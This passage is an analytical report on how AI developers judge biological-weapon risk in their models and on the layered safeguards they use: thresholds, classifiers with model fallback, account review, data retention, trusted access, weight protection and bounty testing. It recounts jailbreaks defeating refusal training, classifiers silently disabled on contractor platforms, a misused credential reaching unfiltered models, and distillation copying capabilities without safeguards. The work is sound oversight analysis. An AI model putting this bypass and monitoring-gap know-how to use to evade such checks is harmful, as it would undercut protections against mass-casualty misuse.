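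There is some evidence that this disclosure was more than advertising. Anthropic included the banned users who returned within days and the projects its classifiers allowed, which a company that only wanted to look good could have left out. It was also more restrained than Weber about the scientists' motives. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but Volz does not say that either of them saw the underlying conversations. Independent experts could examine such records confidentially, which would test the company's interpretation while protecting the scientists' names. Publishing the number of accounts searched, flagged and cleared would also help.

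Reporting of this kind may also change what scientists reveal to AI companies. Anthropic says researchers using its models inadvertently reveal secrets that are valuable for defence, and it hopes that early insight into sensitive research will inform governments. A scientist who reads this has a new reason to tell Claude less or to use a model that nobody monitors. Gounder notes that in the first case, requests that Claude refused could go to another company's model, and that Anthropic did not say which model or whether it answered.

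Other critics objected more to the disclosure being voluntary than to its content. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts, but said that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. According to Common Dreams, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, made a similar complaint in arguing for a ban on catastrophic uses of AI.

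### The reports about ChatGPT

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026. The investigation found that in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies.

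These users seem quite different from Anthropic's scientists. They asked about harmful things directly, and the answers were reportedly pitched at the level of a high school student. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers accurate, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. If so, the 2025 safeguards failed in real use with the kind of person they were supposed to stop. But accurate answers don't give someone a working weapon, and some users may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. The account includes no evidence that anyone acted on the answers.

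OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, according to the Journal. The company said that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The company therefore has to judge credibility largely from what a person has typed, while police can look for purchases, travel and associates that a chatbot developer cannot see. If it reported every alarming question, most reports would probably lead nowhere, and police would be investigating people for what they had asked.

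OpenAI does publish reports of misuse. Its August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, describes accounts that promoted a fake think tank. Investigators can check much of such a case against public websites and social media posts. A private conversation about biology leaves outsiders far less to examine, and publishing it in full could spread the information the company was trying to withhold.

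## How do developers decide that a model needs restrictions?

Developers add restrictions to a model when their tests can no longer show that it is too weak to be dangerous. Until 2025, the leading companies released models on the grounds that the models could not give serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic stopped making that argument with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did the same within months. Since then, the companies have relied on safeguards to justify releasing their strongest models. They still set the thresholds, run many of the tests and judge the results themselves.

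### From a threat to a decision

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where an AI model would help. Anthropic's first threat model for biology concerns individuals or small groups with modest resources who want a known weapon. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It reasons that someone using chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give others a chance to detect them. The company left out radiological and nuclear weapons because it thinks access to materials limits those more than knowledge does.

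The developer sets a capability threshold, tests the model and decides which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that applied in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the matching safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline and includes refusal training. ASL-3 adds classifiers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone would need to run a copy.

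To go without restrictions, a model has to be well below a threshold, because test results are uncertain. Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic (2026) admits in the change log for its policy that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for doing so.

A company can rule out a dangerous ability only if the whole range of plausible results for a model falls below the threshold, and can show that the model has crossed the threshold only if the whole range falls above it. If the range includes the threshold, the company can do neither, and under a precautionary policy it applies the stronger safeguards anyway. This is what developers mean when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability.

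### The thresholds compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has one capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2).

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
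| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Extend such protections to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats |

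For new weapons, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic uses a fixed-year baseline here.

Neither threshold includes a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed either. It instead expects developers to make a strong argument for safety, and acknowledges that developers may disagree greatly about what a good argument is.

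OpenAI also uses two levels. Its "High" level covers help for novices and its "Critical" level help for experts, according to a reader's comment on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog. OpenAI's September 2026 safety report for GPT-6 Astra likewise separated tests of help with known threats from tests of prediction and design.

When Google DeepMind assessed its models in 2025, it grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. In its framework, the company described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did. According to the blog's summary that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all thought their best models might substantially help extremists, but not states, make biological weapons.

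### The change in 2025

According to the AI Lab Watch post, a company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Companies relied on the first argument until the spring of 2025. Earlier criticism on the blog was that their published tests did not support this argument, since models were matching or beating specialists on many biology questions. Few companies had tested how far answering such questions is from making a weapon, though they could reply that the gap is large.

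OpenAI reported that Deep Research, its research agent, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met the "medium" level of its 2023 framework. It still considered the product safe to release. In July 2025, OpenAI said for the first time that a product, ChatGPT Agent, required safeguards for this risk.

Anthropic had made the change two months earlier with Opus 4. In the company's two-day weapons-planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the February *Risk Report*. The ratio of 2.53 was below the ASL-3 threshold of 2.8.

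Anthropic could not rely on that result because of its margin of error. It reported Opus 4's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, so the plausible range was 50% to 76%. The threshold was 2.8 times the internet group's score of 25%, or 70%, which is inside that range. The internet group's score was also uncertain, and if its true average had been 22.5%, Opus 4's 63% would have been exactly 2.8 times as high. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42% plus or minus 11 points. Even the top of its range, 53%, is only 2.1 times the internet group's score, so Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold and left it at ASL-2.

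Other evidence on Opus 4 was also mixed. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have stopped many people. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and did not say that Opus 4 could guide a beginner through the whole process of making a weapon.

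OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI announced that August that Grok 4, which it had released in July, might have dangerous abilities and needed safeguards. A company is supposed to decide what safeguards a model needs before the public can use it.

The new argument for safety is also easier to break, because a capable model can do harm if a filter fails or a thief copies it, while a model that cannot help stays harmless. The developer therefore has to protect the weights as well as watch the users. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* was sceptical about the companies' security. It found Google DeepMind's claim to have basic security credible but thought that level too low, found xAI's claim to be secure against criminals very implausible, and said OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing specific.

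### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* covered all of its models, including those it used only internally. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had never been through the two-day planning trial. Anthropic requires ASL-3 protections for any model with general abilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, so it no longer needs a trial to justify restricting a new leading model. It saves the expensive trials for weaker models, which might need less protection but may have to go through a trial to avoid the restrictions.

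Cheaper automated tests help developers judge each model's capabilities. On one long virology task with a threshold of 0.8, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.64. But Anthropic concluded only that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the threshold for known weapons, and said it was highly uncertain about this.

The rest of the argument concerned safeguards. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need detailed help across dozens of requests over weeks or months. To be of much use, a way around the classifiers would therefore have to work reliably without making the model's answers worse. The company knew of no such method that had been publicly available since May 2025. Testers had found some privately, and blocking them had taken longer than Anthropic hoped. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

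The assumption about time is questionable. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone, and said it was less confident in its safeguards in that case. Its planning trial is some evidence for this, because participants improved their plans a great deal in at most two days. But a better plan may be useless to someone who needs help when an experiment fails, as beginners in the laboratory trial often did.

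For new weapons, Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail what kind of help would matter most, so it could not say which test scores should worry it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational tasks. In trials with biologists, however, protocols written with the model contained several critical errors, and experts found its strategic judgement poor. Anthropic gave these trials more weight and concluded that the model could not substantially help a well-resourced team.

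Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, which is higher than its rating for known weapons. Yet the only safeguard it listed specifically for new weapons was continued testing. This is partly because Anthropic thought an attack with a new weapon would require several unlikely events, since a capable group would have to try to develop one, succeed and then release it. The ASL-3 classifiers on Opus 4.6 presumably also blocked some of the relevant requests, even though Anthropic had designed them for known weapons.

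The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms at some point between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic searched their conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it corrected its February risk rating for its models from "very low" to "low".

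The February argument failed because Anthropic had overlooked a place where its safeguards were switched off. The correction did not concern the models' capabilities, so an outside reviewer who checked only the test scores would also have missed the problem. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps existed.

### Redefining help with new weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says in its change log that the revision better tracks the threat that concerns it.

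Under the new wording, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, even though it found that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. That finding would apparently have been enough to cross the old threshold.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. Almost any good research tool helps a team of scientists, so "significantly help" could cover models that add little danger. A model that replaces one of a few hundred specialists would remove a real obstacle, because a covert programme may be unable to recruit such a person. But a model could also make a team more dangerous without replacing anyone. If the team already has a good specialist and the model halves the time each design takes, the team can try twice as many. Mowshowitz similarly objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new threshold covers only the replacement of experts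 and not other routes.

Anthropic gave the public a version of Mythos 5 called Claude Fable 5, which it says it deliberately launched with almost all biology requests blocked. The company was worried that capable people would present dangerous work as ordinary research. Because Anthropic did not use the new wording to release Mythos 5 without restrictions, whether a model crosses the formal threshold is a poor guide to how much Anthropic restricts it.

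Anthropic reached the same formal conclusion about the next two models. In September, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The claim about known weapons is stronger than the one about Opus 4, where the company had said only that it could not rule out this ability.

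The latest assessment, from November, is of Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two exercises in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made people about 7.5 times as fast. The quoted results include no group that did the task unaided, so this speedup is only an estimate.

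The plans were much less impressive. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. The wording of the threshold therefore matters, because saving a lot of time is plainly significant help, but a model that cannot tell a good idea from a bad one is a poor substitute for a leading specialist.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell below the threshold, but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. Unless that result is specified, each model can be slightly better than the last without any of them triggering a change. The automated tests offer little help with this, because when MCNAIR reviewed Mythos 5.1, the newest one it knew of for this threshold dated from May.

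### What "cannot rule out" can justify

When a company says it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, the reason may be that the model is strong or that the tests are weak. The statement is therefore not evidence that the model can help someone make a weapon. Models already score near the maximum on the standard biology tests, so the statement will be true of nearly every new model.

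It can still be a good reason for restrictions. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is dangerous, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate research they block. Restricting the model is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If we assume a probability of 10% for illustration, the harm prevented has to be more than ten times the cost. A pandemic could easily meet that condition, so a company can sensibly restrict a model that it thinks is probably harmless. But the calculation also depends on *c*, so evidence that justifies a filter on a few narrow topics may not justify one that blocks nearly all of biology.

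In September 2025, Anthropic argued to sceptics that precautions were justified. It described AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and said its own staff disagreed about how large the risk was. Its two main reasons for acting anyway were that a virus could spread far beyond the original target and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle. In the *Risk Report*, it added that there may be few early warnings of such an attack, which makes it risky to wait for proof.

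Other critics, including Brent and McKelvey, think the companies' tests are too reassuring. This is compatible with the sceptics' complaint, because if a test is a poor measure of what happens in real projects, its score cannot prove that a model is either dangerous or safe.

### Who checks the companies?

A company that sets its own threshold can change it when a model gets close. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons and made the level of concern in its trials with biologists harder for a model to reach. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it also required its ASL-3 security to withstand fewer kinds of insider. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* presumed that the company could not meet the old standard. There may have been good reasons for each change, but outsiders have to take the company's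 word for them.

Anthropic also weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the world may be less safe.

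OpenAI's 2025 framework had a narrower exception, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do this only if the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announced it, and its own safeguards remained stronger than the rival's. These exceptions are understandable, since one company's restraint achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere, but they also mean that the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone.

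Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Until governments set that up, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do the job voluntarily. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Next Web reports that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

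Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report about AI that automates research, using some unpublished material from Anthropic, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Although that part was not about biology, the review shows that an evaluator can get confidential access and still publish an unfavorable conclusion.

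SecureBio wants governments to make evaluators' access to models routine. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nobody requires companies to act on the findings. It proposes that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models to testing and address the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits. Evaluators would use standard tests and conditions so that scores for different companies' models could be compared.

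SecureBio says these arrangements should exist before a crisis, because there is unlikely to be one clear moment when a model becomes dangerous in biology. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, after officials became worried about the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Officials making a similar decision about biology would have less evidence, because the harm depends on what people can do in a laboratory.

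SecureBio already tests models for developers, so it would probably benefit from a rule requiring more testing. Its complaints about access are still credible, because other evaluators also have difficulty getting versions of models that don't refuse requests. Independent testing would not settle what to measure, because an outside body using the existing benchmarks would still have to show that models with higher scores make beginners more dangerous in a real laboratory. SecureBio also does not say who should have the authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

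Some developers publish too little for anyone to check their safeguards. In the summer of 2025, AI Lab Watch thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind had published almost no details. xAI said it had "filters" but didn't explain what they were or how well they worked, and no outside assessment of them was public. The blog thought that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing" on safety. That is now too harsh as a general description, since Reflection AI published detailed biology results for its own open-weight model and 12 others in 2026. Openness also affects who gets criticised. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies had similar failures.

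## What do the restrictions consist of, and how well do they work?

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer can therefore put several restrictions around one model and loosen some of them for people it trusts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. They differ only in their restrictions. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

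### Refusal training

Refusal training needs no system outside the model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. It probably stops someone who asks directly for help making a weapon and gives up after a refusal.

The model can judge a request only from the conversation, so it cannot check whether a person who mentions a vaccine laboratory works in one. Prompts known as jailbreaks can also get a model to answer questions that its training would normally make it refuse. Because the same model both decides which questions to answer and answers them, a successful jailbreak removes the protection this training provides altogether.

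Stricter training also leads to more refusals of harmless questions. No single setting suits everyone when one model serves both schoolchildren and drug companies, and separate systems around the model are easier to adjust for different users. (Some developers also keep hazardous material out of the training data, which matters most for models that people can download.)

### Classifiers on requests and answers

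The biology classifiers on Fable check both users' requests and the model's answers, which helps because a request can look harmless until the answer supplies the details. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when a classifier was triggered on Fable 5, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 5, which was less capable in biology. The company calls this a fallback. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the system refused the request.

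To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules about what to allow, produces training examples from the rules, and trains and tests the classifier on them. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the line. The margin was very wide when Fable 5 came out in June, and narrowing it in August cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

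In 2025 Anthropic's aim had been much narrower. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company as wanting to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. A narrow filter suited its original concern with novices and known weapons, but a filter meant to stop specialists with new ideas has to be broader.

Falling back to a second model protects people only if that model is much less useful to someone with bad intentions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a protein-design test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. Mythos 5.1, released only in September, had scored 79.1%. One design test is only weak evidence about weapons, and the ordinary version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards. But as the Opus models improve, Anthropic has to keep checking that they are still weak enough to be a safe fallback.

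Classifiers also use computing power on every request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said its bioweapons classifiers account for around 5% of the total cost of running its models. OpenAI has said its safety reasoning can take up to 16% of its computing power while it introduces a new model.

A classifier that judges each request separately gives a persistent user many chances. If it misses 1% of harmful requests at random, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But the classifier will also have flagged about 99 requests from one account, which is easy to notice if anyone looks at the account as a whole.

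### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests flagged by even a very accurate classifier will be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives ten million requests and ten of them are harmful. Suppose also that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless requests.

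Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

*h* × *s* ÷ [*h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*]

Here *h* is one in a million, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would barely change either figure, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless requests.

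Lowering *f* helps more, and so does checking the account for a second sign, such as a long run of related requests from someone with no connection to any laboratory. Suppose that half of the harmful users show this second sign, compared with one in 200 of the harmless users whose requests the classifier flagged. For simplicity, assume that each request comes from a different account.

| Method | Harmful cases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
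|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | About 10 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Classifier with 85% fewer false alarms | About 10 | About 1,500 | About 1 in 150 |
| Original classifier plus the second sign | About 5 | About 50 | About 1 in 11 |

With the second sign, reviewers can look closely at 55 accounts instead of 10,000. They will miss about half of the harmful users, but the classifier will still have blocked those users' requests. Repeated alarms would be a poor second sign because a working virologist might set off the classifier every day.

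The number of false alarms a company can accept depends on what happens after each one. Sending 10,000 harmless requests to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but banning 10,000 innocent people or reporting them to the police would be indefensible. A company can therefore let a broad classifier switch requests to the weaker model automatically, but require much stronger evidence before closing an account.

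### Review of whole accounts

Reviewing a whole account can reveal a project that no single message shows. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across several sessions and accounts. Investigators can also look for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. In 2025 Anthropic was already paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and new jailbreaks.

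The company can then close the account, warn other developers or inform the authorities. TIME reported that Anthropic removes users who repeatedly try to jailbreak its models. The main weakness of account review is that it often happens after the model has answered, as it did in several of the September 2026 cases.

Investigations also take skilled staff. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. The first version will look for cyberattacks on some Anthropic products, so it will not immediately reduce the workload of people who investigate biological misuse. The system would also make mistakes, which would matter more than a classifier's mistakes if it could close accounts.

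### Data retention

A company can review an account's history only if it has kept the messages. Many businesses prefer zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. A classifier can still block a request, but nobody can connect that request with one from three weeks earlier. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. It said it would not train on business customers' data without permission.

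Stored messages allowed Anthropic to review past use after it discovered that its biology classifiers had not run on its contractors' platforms. A single internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, but the transcripts still existed. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts.

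The search was limited by the ability of the model that read the transcripts. But if Anthropic had kept these transcripts for just 30 days, it could have checked only about one of the eleven months. Likewise, a 30-day record holds only part of a customer's project that lasts for months.

Keeping data reduces privacy. Businesses complained that the data retention requirement made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information, and in September Anthropic dropped it for enterprise customers (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). In August, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and answers.

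Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, leaves the records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of activity for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. They send any warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the messages.

Warning the customer should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the customer has a strong reason to act. It is much weaker if the organisation itself is doing the dangerous work, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. Help Net Security points out that customers must now provide the staff to handle these warnings. A bank's security team may be good at spotting stolen credentials but have nobody who can judge a conversation about virology.

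Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the review across sessions that it had described as necessary. It has been stricter with Mythos 5.2, which requires 30-day retention by default. The temporary exception covers some cybersecurity customers who already had zero retention, but not life scientists.

### Identity checks and trusted access

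The layers described so far cannot establish who a user is. In a trusted access programme, a company asks users to identify themselves and relaxes some restrictions for those with a good reason to do sensitive work. Suppose one in a million users from the general public is dangerous, but only one in ten million vetted scientists is. Filtering the scientists' requests would then prevent less harm per person and block far more useful work.

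OpenAI has two such levels for biology. The first gives vetted organisations fuller use of its mainstream models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, connection to an organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and it may use the access only for purposes OpenAI has approved.

The terms also set out conditions for the organisation:

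- It should have channels for reporting misconduct, and controls against insiders such as regular reviews of who has access.
- A named person should be responsible for monitoring how staff use the programme.
- It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

OpenAI can suspend access at any time without a refund. These conditions make sense because a university or company knows its own staff far better than an AI developer does. But OpenAI depends heavily on what the organisation reports about itself, though it can ask for more documents. The conditions are also easier to meet for a large institution with a compliance office than for a company of three people, where the person monitoring access may be the one using it.

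The second level is GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model that OpenAI built for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that sponsors access for vetted developers who are building defences against outbreaks. Qualified groups anywhere in the world can apply. OpenAI has also opened the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners. Early users of the model include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software that checks DNA orders for dangerous designs, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development.

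Anthropic was more restrictive about location at first. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, *Made with Fable 5.1* said that only certain US organisations could use the model, though the company planned to include international partners. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards suited to research and keeps the other safeguards in place.

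An identity check can exclude unknown users, but it cannot reveal what a qualified person intends. The government scientist whom US investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letter attacks would probably have passed an employment check. Users with trusted access therefore still need monitoring, and a mistake in vetting or monitoring them matters more because they face fewer restrictions.

Anthropic had relied on outside firms to screen the people on its unfiltered platforms, and many of those firms could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's own threat model, The Next Web reports. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and ended the access the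 same day.

### Protection of the parameters

The classifiers, records and identity checks are on the developer's systems, so a stolen copy of the model would run without them. A thief could also try to train away its refusals. Protecting the parameters therefore means monitoring the developer's own staff, computers and data centres, whereas the other layers are used to monitor customers.

Anthropic says its measures are meant to protect model parameters against "most attackers". It wants to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has also prototyped how its research would run under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, and measured how much this would reduce productivity. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments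 soon.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its parameters, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic says that people often do it on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. The resulting model may have no safeguards. Anthropic says the only case in its September misuse report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation. The company strengthened its defences against distillation in Fable 5.1, but the change disrupted some customers' software. Account review and identity checks also help, because thousands of fake accounts are harder to create when each one needs a verifiable person behind it.

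### How companies test the safeguards

A classifier can flag requests it should allow and miss requests it should flag, and companies need to measure both errors. Anthropic reported that its August update reduced fallbacks by 85%. It said the new classifier still "generally" fired on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how many such requests it missed. A company can always reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, so the 85% reduction alone does not show that the classifier got better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

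Developers also offer outsiders payments, called bug bounties, for finding weaknesses that their own staff may have missed. Outside testers have got past the safeguards of leading models, and TIME reported that one earned $25,000 for finding a weakness that Anthropic then fixed. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the reward was too small to interest the right people.

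In 2026 Anthropic compared its bounties with an automated system for testing its biological weapons classifiers. Both used the same eight questions on three generations of the classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

This result helps Anthropic, which can now test a new classifier thoroughly in two days. It also makes a bounty with few successful entries less reassuring, since the entrants may have missed weaknesses that were there. An attacker might eventually build a similar system, though Anthropic could have had advantages in computing power or knowledge of its own defences. The published comparison ranks the system against people but doesn't include how far either got, so it doesn't show whether the third generation of classifiers was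 harder to defeat than the first.

Anthropic says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues more broadly that there is no foolproof way to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks. That fairly describes every layer here, but a safeguard that stops most attempts, or makes each one slower and easier to notice, still reduces the risk.

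Outside evaluators could check the companies' results, but the companies can withhold access. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). This was reportedly the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing.

### A proposed common standard

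Each company chooses its own tests, so nobody can easily tell whose safeguards work better. A technical report from GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations for changing this:

1. Developers should test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, and report results for each category of biological risk along with the rate of false alarms on harmless requests.
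2. They should report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when someone has done so.
3. They should assess each major way of offering a model separately.
4. They should say in advance how safeguards will become stronger as the model's biological uplift increases, even within one capability tier.
5. They should report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
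6. They should offer trusted access to vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. They should add other oversight if they relax the restrictions on the model for those researchers.

The first recommendation would require developers to report false alarms and test performance together, which would supply the figure missing from Anthropic's August announcement. The second matters because a bypass may make a model's answers worse, in which case counting successful bypasses would overstate the danger.

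Separ
ate assessments of each major way of offering a model are especially important for a model like Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has the same parameters but looser restrictions, so a single verdict on "the model" would mean little. Separate assessments might also have led Anthropic to examine its contractor platforms sooner, if it had counted an internal platform as a major way of offering the model.

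If the questions in a shared benchmark become public, developers can tune their classifiers to them, and detailed questions about weapons should not be public anyway. An independent body would probably have to hold the questions and run the tests, which requires access that evaluators do not always get.

The GovAI report acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model, and often leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all the layers into overall "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels would be more informative if they were based on the weakest route to the model rather than an average. If nine routes block 99% of harmful requests and a tenth blocks none, the average is still 89%, but an attacker who finds the tenth route faces no filter.

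### The burden on legitimate science

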